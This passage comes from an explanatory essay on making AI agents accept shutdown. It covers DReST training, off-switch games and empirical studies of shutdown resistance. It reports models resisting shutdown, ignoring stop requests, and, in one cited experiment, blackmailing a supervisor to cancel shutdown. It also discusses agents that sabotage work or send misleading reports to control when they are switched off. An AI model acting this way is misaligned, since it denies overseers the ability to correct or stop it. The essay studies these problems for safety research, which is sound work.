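Usefulness = Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) × E(*C* | *L* = *l*) / max E(*C* | *L* = *l*)

The maximum in the second formula is over all possible policies. With two lengths, the Neutrality score is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 if it leaves the button alone and a coin worth 4 if it steps on the button. A perfect agent steps on the button half the time and collects the most valuable coin it can reach at each length. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that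 maximizes expected DReST reward also maximizes both measures if the agent repeats the task at least once.

These formulas need positive scores, so a designer can't apply them directly to deviation penalties. If every reward were negative, multiplying by 0.9 would shrink the penalty for a repeated length and multiplying by 1.11 would increase the penalty for a new one, so the agent would learn to repeat the same length. Usefulness would also go up as the store got warmer, since a loss of 2 points divided by the best possible loss of 0.24 is more than 8. Scoring the agent on hours in range avoids both problems.

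### What the trained agents did

The 2024 agents learned in a single grid, but Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new ones. A later version of the same study, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports Usefulness scores of 0.74 for both algorithms and Neutrality scores of 0.75 and 0.77. The agents were 11% and 18% more useful by this measure than agents trained on plain coin rewards, possibly because choosing at random reduced overfitting. They still missed about a quarter of the coins available at their chosen lengths.

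The later version also covers two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned them on 2,048 written choices between runs that were good or bad and short or long. On new kinds of task, Qwen's average chance of choosing a long run fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both models almost always avoided the bad run of each length.

A further test is closer to shutdown resistance. In each of its 500 prompts, the model could give up some score to make shutdown likely to come later. Doing so always raised the expected score overall but lowered it for any given shutdown time, much like disabling the switch in the vaccine store.

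| Model | Average chance of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Prompts where this was the likeliest answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62%, 30% | 59%, 1% |
| Llama | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

The training examples contained no choices under uncertainty, so this is evidence that what the model learned carries over to them. The model's safety depends on how staff run it. If it always gives its most likely answer, it will almost never interfere. If it samples answers at random, as language models often do, Qwen would interfere about 3 times in 10. If it faced one such choice a day, with an independent 30% chance of interfering each time, it would have a 3% chance of going ten days without interfering.

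Llama also overgeneralized from its training and tended to avoid influencing shutdown, even when influencing it improved the model's score at every length. A vaccine agent with this fault might not replace a failing compressor, because a working compressor would also make staff less likely to switch the agent off.

All these tests used small grids or multiple-choice questions, and the researchers plan to move on to agents that do longer computer tasks. They name only two other approaches to the shutdown problem that have experimental support. Orseau and Armstrong train agents with learning methods that are safe to interrupt. Hudson trains an agent to act as if it could refuse any shutdown request without penalty, but to accept requests once they are made. Because this agent plans as if it could refuse, it gains nothing by preventing a request, but it also may not bother to prepare the vials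 for shutdown.

A reply posted with the later version concedes that POST doesn't prevent an agent from creating helpers. The reply adds that exact copies would also have no preference about when they shut down, and that a capable copy with different preferences would be hard to make. The original agent also wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide the attempt, so people would have a good chance of noticing it.

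### Thorstad's objection about lost performance

Thorstad compares a POST agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather have kept the money. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a POST agent does its best for each possible length of its run but ignores that it could run for longer.

In Thorstad's example, the button extends a run from two steps to five. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, while a POST agent presses it only half the time. The more valuable the coins that need a long run, the more the POST agent loses on average. This loss has no upper limit, even though the agent's Usefulness remains perfect. In the vaccine store with no backup, an agent that chose at random between guaranteed runs of 24 and 240 hours would lose about 109 points on average, while one that always chose the longer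 run would lose 2.4.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but they don't use that measure because an agent could score well only by always choosing the longer run, which is the preference they want to remove. For real work they propose Neutrality+, which lets an agent take the chance of shutdown as fixed and still invest in the future. Suppose cleaning the refrigerator's coils loses 0.5 points now and saves 0.005 points an hour. The agent does 0.38 points worse over 24 hours and 0.70 better over 240, so the sum favours cleaning. The researchers haven't yet tested whether agents trained this way are useful in the ordinary sense.

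For most standing tasks, the objection is weaker than it looks in the grid. Staff are supposed to decide how long the vaccine agent runs, so they lose little if it doesn't try to extend its own run. The objection matters more when staying on is part of the job, as it is for a robot that has to recharge its own battery. A designer could count only an instruction from staff as shutdown. Among runs of the same length, those in which the robot ran out of charge would then be worse, so it would have a reason to keep its battery charged. But it would also have a reason to stop a technician from unplugging it without first giving the instruction.

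### Keeping the agent unsure of the set point

An agent that doesn't know exactly what people want may have a reason to let them switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in 2017 as the off-switch game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) re-examines it. In this game, the agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn them from what the person does. It can act immediately, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

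Suppose a batch of vaccine arrives with a smudged label. There is a 0.7 chance that 5 °C is the right set point, in which case continuing to cool the batch is worth +10, and a 0.3 chance that it should be frozen, in which case continuing is worth −20. Continuing regardless is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent defers to a pharmacist who knows the batch, the pharmacist lets it continue only when 5 °C is right, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

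The off switch is therefore worth 6 points to this agent, so unlike an agent with utility indifference, it has a reason to repair a broken switch.

People make mistakes, however. If the pharmacist makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in each case, deferring is worth

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3 × *e* × 20 = 7 − 13*e*.

Deferring beats acting regardless only while the error rate *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46. Reducing the error rate from 30% to 10% raises the value of deferring from 3.1 to 5.7, so the agent has a reason to keep the pharmacist well informed. Unlike the indifference methods, this method therefore gives the agent some incentive to meet the vigilance condition.

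Deference weakens as the agent becomes more certain of the set point.

| Chance that 5 °C is right | Acting regardless | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

If the agent is certain that its action is good, it gains nothing by asking a perfect judge, who would always let it continue. A judge who sometimes makes mistakes could only make things worse, so the agent does better by ignoring the switch.

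This is a serious weakness in a job with no end date, because the agent keeps learning. Suppose that if the set point were wrong, staff would have a 1% chance each hour of noticing and correcting it. After 500 hours without a correction, the chance that 5 °C is right has risen from 0.7 to about 0.997, and the agent defers only if the pharmacist's error rate is below about 0.6%. So three weeks without a correction can remove most of the agent's reason to accept shutdown. If the agent knows that each delivery might need a different temperature, its uncertainty returns with every delivery.

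The agent can also be certain and wrong. Carey and Everitt cite earlier work showing that such agents may ignore instructions if they start with inaccurate beliefs about what people want, or if the person giving them isn't fully rational. Inaccurate beliefs are the more worrying case, because correcting such errors is a main reason for having an off switch. Neth's *Off-switching not guaranteed*, which Thorstad cites, challenges this approach.

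Benavoli and colleagues proved that an agent will always stay under a fully rational person's supervision. If the person's rationality is limited, the agent must also represent its uncertainty about what the person wants, rather than rely on a single best guess. They found that the way designers collect preferences can make people look less rational than they are. A nurse choosing between a slightly higher risk of freezing and a slightly higher risk of warming may be unable to compare them, and choose differently on different days. The agent would interpret this as error and have less reason to defer. Letting the nurse answer "I can't compare these" would avoid the problem.

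### Ranking the instruction above the score

Benavoli and colleagues' own solution to the shutdown problem gives the shutdown instruction lexical priority. The agent first compares its options by whether they follow the instruction, and considers the temperature only to break ties. No number of warm hours can outweigh disobedience, so nobody has to calculate compensation. The agent ranks being off higher if the person says "shut down" and staying on higher if the person says "don't shut down". Benavoli and colleagues warn that this simple idea is hard to learn from examples of people's choices.

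If the ranking covered only instructions already given, the vaccine agent would obey the technician but could still email beforehand to cancel the visit. With no instruction to disobey, the agent would choose by temperature score, and the email would save it 23.76 points. The designer therefore has to rank interfering with an instruction, including through misleading reports, as low as disobeying it. Giving obedience absolute priority also causes a problem when results are uncertain, because an agent that ranks options by their chance of obedience would let every vial spoil to raise that chance from 99.98% to 99.99%. Treating all chances above some threshold as equal would prevent this, but someone has to choose the threshold.

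### Making shutdown the goal

The opposite approach is to build shutdown-seeking agents. According to *Towards shutdownable agents*, Goldstein and Robinson (2025) suggest giving the agent the goal of shutting itself down, with useful work as the means. The agent then has no reason to resist shutdown. But staff have to keep the switch out of its reach, or it will shut down at once, like the agents with negative rewards in Martin and colleagues' model.

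In the vaccine store, suppose the agent scores 100 points when it shuts down, its discount factor is 0.99 per hour, and only staff can operate the switch. Staff promise to shut the agent down after 100 hours of good work, which is worth 36.6 points to it now. If it lets the vials get warm, they will shut it down within two hours, which is worth at least 98 points. The agent therefore has a strong reason to do its job badly. It accepts shutdown, but it can do damage to make staff want to shut it down, and nothing in its goal protects the vials afterwards.

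The designer could award the points only if the vials are in good condition at shutdown. That would suit a job with a clear end, such as cooling one delivery and handing it over. An ongoing task has no clear end, so staff would have to divide it into time-limited assignments and restart the agent after each one.

### Choosing a method for the task

These methods can be combined. For example, same-length preferences could remove the agent's incentive to resist shutdown, while uncertainty about the set point could give it a reason to ask for advice. The table pairs each method with the kind of maintenance task where its main weakness does the least harm.

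| Maintenance task | Method | What staff still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Short repairs of predictable length, with a tested backup | Utility indifference and a small tampering penalty | Test the switch and arrange the handover themselves |
| An open-ended job with shutdowns of unpredictable length | Same-length preferences, with the hours after shutdown included in the score | Maintain the backup and watch for reckless behaviour |
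| Changing stock with uncertain set points, and an expert on call | Uncertainty about the set point | Make sure the agent becomes uncertain again with each delivery |
| A settled set point, where staff must be able to overrule the agent | Lexical priority for shutdown instructions | Check the temperature with instruments the agent can't alter |
| One delivery to cool and hand over | Shutdown as the goal | Inspect the vials before awarding the points |
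| A plant with no safe off state, such as a ventilator | None of these alone | Arrange a fallback first, so that shutdown can meet the caution condition |

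## Testing whether an agent resists shutdown during a standing task

A designer can work out on paper whether the vaccine agent has a reason to resist shutdown, but only an experiment can show whether it will. This is especially true if the agent is a language model, which may never calculate a score. Several groups have told language-model agents to stop partway through a job and recorded what the agents did. Nearly all of those jobs had an end, so the results are only indirect evidence about an agent that has to keep vials cold for years.

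### A shutdown notice in the middle of a maths test

*Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the best-known experiment, which Thorstad describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

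According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt told it to comply even if shutdown interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

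Thorstad finds the high initial rates unsurprising because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

### What clearer instructions changed

Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated a similar setup in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro had to collect maths problems with a command and submit all the answers at the end. On the third use, Gemini was told that the next use would shut it down, so complying meant never submitting the answers. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if Gemini used the command again immediately, so looking around first or submitting early counted as a failure.

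| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was dealing with | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| A warning that a shutdown notice might come and that it must comply | 84% |
| A clear statement that allowing shutdown came before everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| No instruction about shutdown, but the notice came after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

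Each row covers 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in tests of 500 runs.

When Gemini disobeyed the warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its work. In 33% of the failures without a warning and 89% of the failures with one, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that conflicting instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive, although they didn't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

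Rajamanoharan and Nanda's clearest prompt gave shutdown priority and also told Gemini to keep using the command, because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept shutdown by doing nothing. Since they made both changes at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They also tried the clarified prompts written by Palisade Research, the group behind the original maths test, and Gemini resisted shutdown more with those. They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere.

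### Shutdown requests inside recorded work

We can learn little from a maths test about how agents respond during other work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) built a method that turns any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test. They cut the record at some point, insert a request to stop, and give the result to the model as if the model were in the middle of the job. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a signature check that confirms whether the request came from its trusted operator. Postponing, refusing, and issuing another task command all count as non-compliance. The test software blocks task commands, so no work continues.

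Biyani and colleagues used 50 records from each of three sources: software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and real developers' sessions with a coding agent from SWE-chat. They tested seven models with six shutdown requests at ten points in each record, for a total of 63,000 planned tests.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
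| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are far below those in the maths test. But the models here received a direct request, a list of ways to answer it and a means of checking who sent it, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models are safer.

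The rates also leave out responses in which the model neither stopped nor did any work. On Terminal-Bench, such responses made up 20% of DeepSeek's total and 14.4% of Qwen's, so Qwen registered a stop only 73.9% of the time. Someone who needs the vaccine agent to hand over control would want to count those failures too.

Some models carried on even after learning that the request was genuine. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses followed a successful signature check. Some of the non-compliance looks like confusion about the controls, though. When the request was a plain "Stop now", the model said it accepted the request but chose the option to postpone in nearly half of the non-compliant responses that an automated judge could label. Qwen produced almost all the non-compliance with that request.

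The judge also sorted the other reasons models gave. On Terminal-Bench, the most common was that the request looked suspicious (38.6%), followed by putting the task first (22%). On SWE-bench, models gave no reason in 52.1% of non-compliant responses and said the work was nearly finished in 14.4%. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that the stated reasons may not be what caused the behaviour.

A request that said the task had been cancelled produced the least non-compliance in all three settings, between 0.3% and 1.1%. This fits the idea that models resist shutdown in order to finish a task, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. But the six requests differed in several ways, so the result is only weak support for that explanation.

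On SWE-bench, the non-compliance rate rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the record to 1.2% in the last, partly because more models claimed to be almost done. On Terminal-Bench, the rate peaked at 4.5% around the middle and ended at 1.9%, while on SWE-chat it stayed roughly flat.

### Requests that anyone could have sent

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check or any named operator. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen, from 3.9% to 29.1% for Kimi, and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. In 77% of the non-compliant responses across both benchmarks, the model carried on without choosing to postpone or refuse.

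Ignoring an unsigned message may be sensible, because a stranger could have written it. To test whether models do this, the researchers hid shutdown requests in files and search results that the models read while working. Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 requests, Grok 4.6 for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. An agent that stops for any message is dangerous in a vaccine store, where a line in a delivery note could make it stop and let the vials warm up. A shutdown test should therefore include false requests as well as real ones.

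### Resistance before anyone asks

Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score in these tests if it persuaded its operator never to request shutdown. The vaccine agent that emails a technician to cancel a visit would be an example.

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails. From these it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a model can act in advance to prevent a shutdown, but one constructed scenario can't show how often it would do so while running a refrigerator.

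Developers' published safety results don't show whether an agent resists shutdown during a standing task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties", which is too broad to give a rate of shutdown resistance. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. But an agent can stay within its authorised target and still ignore a request to stop. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

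### Agents that need energy to survive

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) came closer to testing a maintenance task. The agents moved around a grid, lost energy at every step and died when it ran out. The prompt included these rules and a list of possible actions, such as sharing energy, reproducing, and killing other agents for their energy, but no instruction to survive.

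In one test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models did so in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. When the researchers added a sentence telling GPT-4o it was a player in a simulation game, its rate fell to 16.7%. The reported rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o's 83.3% represents five attacks in six trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

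In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o complied every time when the route was safe, but only 33.3% of the time when it had to cross poison that would soon kill it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time. Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's lower compliance as self-preservation overriding the task. But the agents that went ahead got only about half as far as on the safe route, presumably because they died, so an agent whose only goal was the treasure might also have turned back in order to survive long enough to collect it.

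Energy differs from the temperature of a vaccine store because an agent that runs out of energy dies. The agents also had no set point, and the simulation, like the earlier experiments on avoiding surprise, had no off switch or request to shut down. Its one hint about bounded needs is that once energy was plentiful and the population had reached its limit, GPT-4.1-mini's agents mostly stayed where they were, while GPT-4o's kept exploring.

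### Three explanations for the same behaviour

A model that keeps working after a request to stop may be trying to finish its task. This explanation fits Gemini's reasoning about its maths answers, its perfect compliance once it had submitted them, and the low rate of non-compliance when tasks were cancelled.

The agent may instead be unsure which instruction takes priority. The improvement from 7% to 84% to 100% as the prompt became clearer supports this explanation, as does the fact that some models accepted a request but chose to postpone carrying it out.

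Alternatively, the agent may have learned a general tendency to persist, perhaps from human writing. Masumori and Ikegami favour this explanation for their results. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, and reports that the models may be reproducing patterns learned from human data. This is at best indirect evidence about what a model does when it faces shutdown itself.

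The first two explanations are hard to separate. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that the models had recognised that shutdown would interfere with their goal, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. If so, a clear instruction would stop the resistance without removing the reason for it. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown to finish a task set in the prompt is different from a general drive for self-preservation, and that the experiment provides little evidence of such a drive.

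The reader's point matters more for the vaccine store. The prompt gives the agent a maintenance goal with no end date, so the agent has a reason to stay on for as long as the goal applies, even without a survival drive. But the researcher's distinction affects the remedy. If the reason to stay on comes only from the prompt, a clear rule in the prompt may be enough to keep the agent from resisting shutdown.

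### Thorstad's reasons for caution

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will too. He objects to inferring from this that they would resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and he gives four reasons for caution about the maths experiment.

The task involved no significant harm, so the result doesn't seem to show how a model would respond if staying on would cause a disaster. The same is true of the coding tests. A model that ignores a shutdown request to finish a software repair might still stop if it knew vials were spoiling.

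Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task. Biyani and colleagues have since found non-compliance in three settings, which reduces this problem, although all three involve software.

His third reason is that the problem lay largely with Grok 4, one of the thirteen models tested. That is true when the models were told to comply with shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, so a designer can't rely on the choice of model to prevent resistance if the prompt doesn't mention shutdown.

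Thorstad cites the Google DeepMind result that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance. He concludes that developers should state and explain shutdown requests clearly, especially where a catastrophe could result. This is good advice for any vaccine store, though the signature tests show that a clear request doesn't always work.

### Most of the tasks have an end

No published experiment appears to have told a language-model agent to keep a variable in range indefinitely, then asked it to stop. Unlike a maths test or a software repair, such a task has no end point. *Towards shutdownable agents* trained models on choices between runs of different lengths, but it used multiple-choice questions rather than interrupting work in progress. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) says that behaviour under a standing mandate has not been measured, but the paper is about when an assistant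 should act without being asked, not about shutdown.

The existing results could overstate or understate how much models would resist shutdown during a standing task. If models resist in order to finish a task, they may resist less when the task has no end. If they resist because shutdown stops them from achieving a goal, they may resist more when the goal covers years instead of an hour. The reassuring control in which Gemini complied after finishing its task has no equivalent in the vaccine store, where the task is never finished.

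### A test for the vaccine store

The test could use a simulated store with a thermometer, a compressor, a message account and a long operating log. Following Biyani and colleagues, the tester would cut the log at several points, the same in every condition, and insert a shutdown request at each. The agent would see a month of past work, which makes a standing job more believable than just telling the agent that the job has no end date.

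In the baseline condition, the agent has no end date and is scored under version (a), where penalties continue after shutdown. The store is at 5 °C and has no backup. A signed message reads "Please shut down now" but doesn't specify whether this takes priority over keeping the vials cold. The shutdown is permanent. The tester then changes one thing at a time.

The table separates two versions of the unfinished-task explanation because they predict different results. An agent might resist shutdown to protect its score, or just because it wants to finish what it has started. Each entry gives the predicted change in resistance from the baseline.

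| Change | Protecting the score | Finishing a job | Unclear instructions | Learned persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring stops at shutdown | Disappears | None | None | None |
| The job ends in 24 hours | Falls | Rises near the end | None | None |
| A tested backup takes over | Falls sharply | None | Falls somewhat | None |
| The store is at 9 °C and cooling | Almost none | Rises | None | None |
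| The request takes priority and explains how to stop | Falls if obedience matters more | May fall | Disappears | May fall |

In the fourth row, the store is at 9 °C. If the agent can cool it by one degree an hour, the store needs an hour to get back into range. It will be too warm for that hour whether or not the agent shuts down, so an agent protecting its score has almost the same reason to resist as it would at 5 °C. But an agent that wants to finish cooling the store has a reason to resist that it wouldn't have at 5 °C.

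The last row is the least useful for telling the explanations apart, because a clear request could reduce resistance under all of them. The maths experiments mainly varied this factor, which helps explain why researchers still disagree about the cause.

The tester could look for learned persistence by adding a condition with a perfect backup, a clear signed request and no repair in progress. Any remaining resistance would be hard to attribute to the vials, the score or confusion. Telling a language model about a scoring rule is also different from training it on one. A model may protect vaccines because of what it has learned about medicine, regardless of the scoring rule in the prompt. Repeating the baseline with bottles of coloured water would help detect this.

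A separate condition should test whether the agent tries to prevent a shutdown before anyone asks it to stop. The agent finds tomorrow's shutdown in the maintenance calendar, and the tester records whether it tries to postpone the maintenance visit or sends misleading reports about the store.

The test also needs a definition of resistance. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a useful grading rule. The judge looks at what the agent is trying to do about the shutdown and ignores its tone, because an agent can be polite while trying to avoid shutdown or sentimental while accepting it.

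That rule counts any attempt to delay as resistance, which would be too strict for an agent that asks for ten minutes to move the vials. The tester can instead let the agent alert a nurse and stop in the same step. The agent then doesn't need to delay to protect the vials, and the tester can score how well it hands over the task separately. Doing nothing should also have its own category, as it did in the coding tests.

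The agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. For the SWE-chat sessions, the average estimate rose from 0.43 before the shutdown exchange to 0.79 once it was included. The benchmark transcripts scored above 0.9 even before the request. Real logs from a vaccine store would therefore probably make a better test than invented ones. However, the two models' estimates may not match what the tested agent believed.

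### How many runs are enough

If an agent never resists in *n* independent runs, the highest true rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

or roughly 3/*n*. No resistance in 100 runs therefore still allows a true rate of about 3%. Gemini's 1,000 compliant runs allow about 0.3%.

A 3% rate of resistance would matter in a standing job because staff may ask the agent to stop many times. With one request a week and an independent 3% chance of resistance each time, the agent has a 79% chance of resisting at least once in a year. To be 95% confident that this yearly chance is below 5%, the tester would need about 3,040 runs with no resistance.

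Repeating the same situation many times provides less information than this formula assumes. If 100 runs use only ten logs, and the agent always responds the same way to the same log, the 100 runs provide only as much information as ten. Observing no resistance would then still be compatible with a true resistance rate of up to 26%. Biyani and colleagues accounted for this by treating each task and all its responses as a single unit when they calculated uncertainty.

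Comparing two conditions takes more runs than testing one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in resistance from 15% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 140 runs per condition. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 per condition. Many of the models in the coding tests had rates of 1% or less, so a small trial on the vaccine store could easily find no difference between conditions even if adding a backup halved the rate of resistance.
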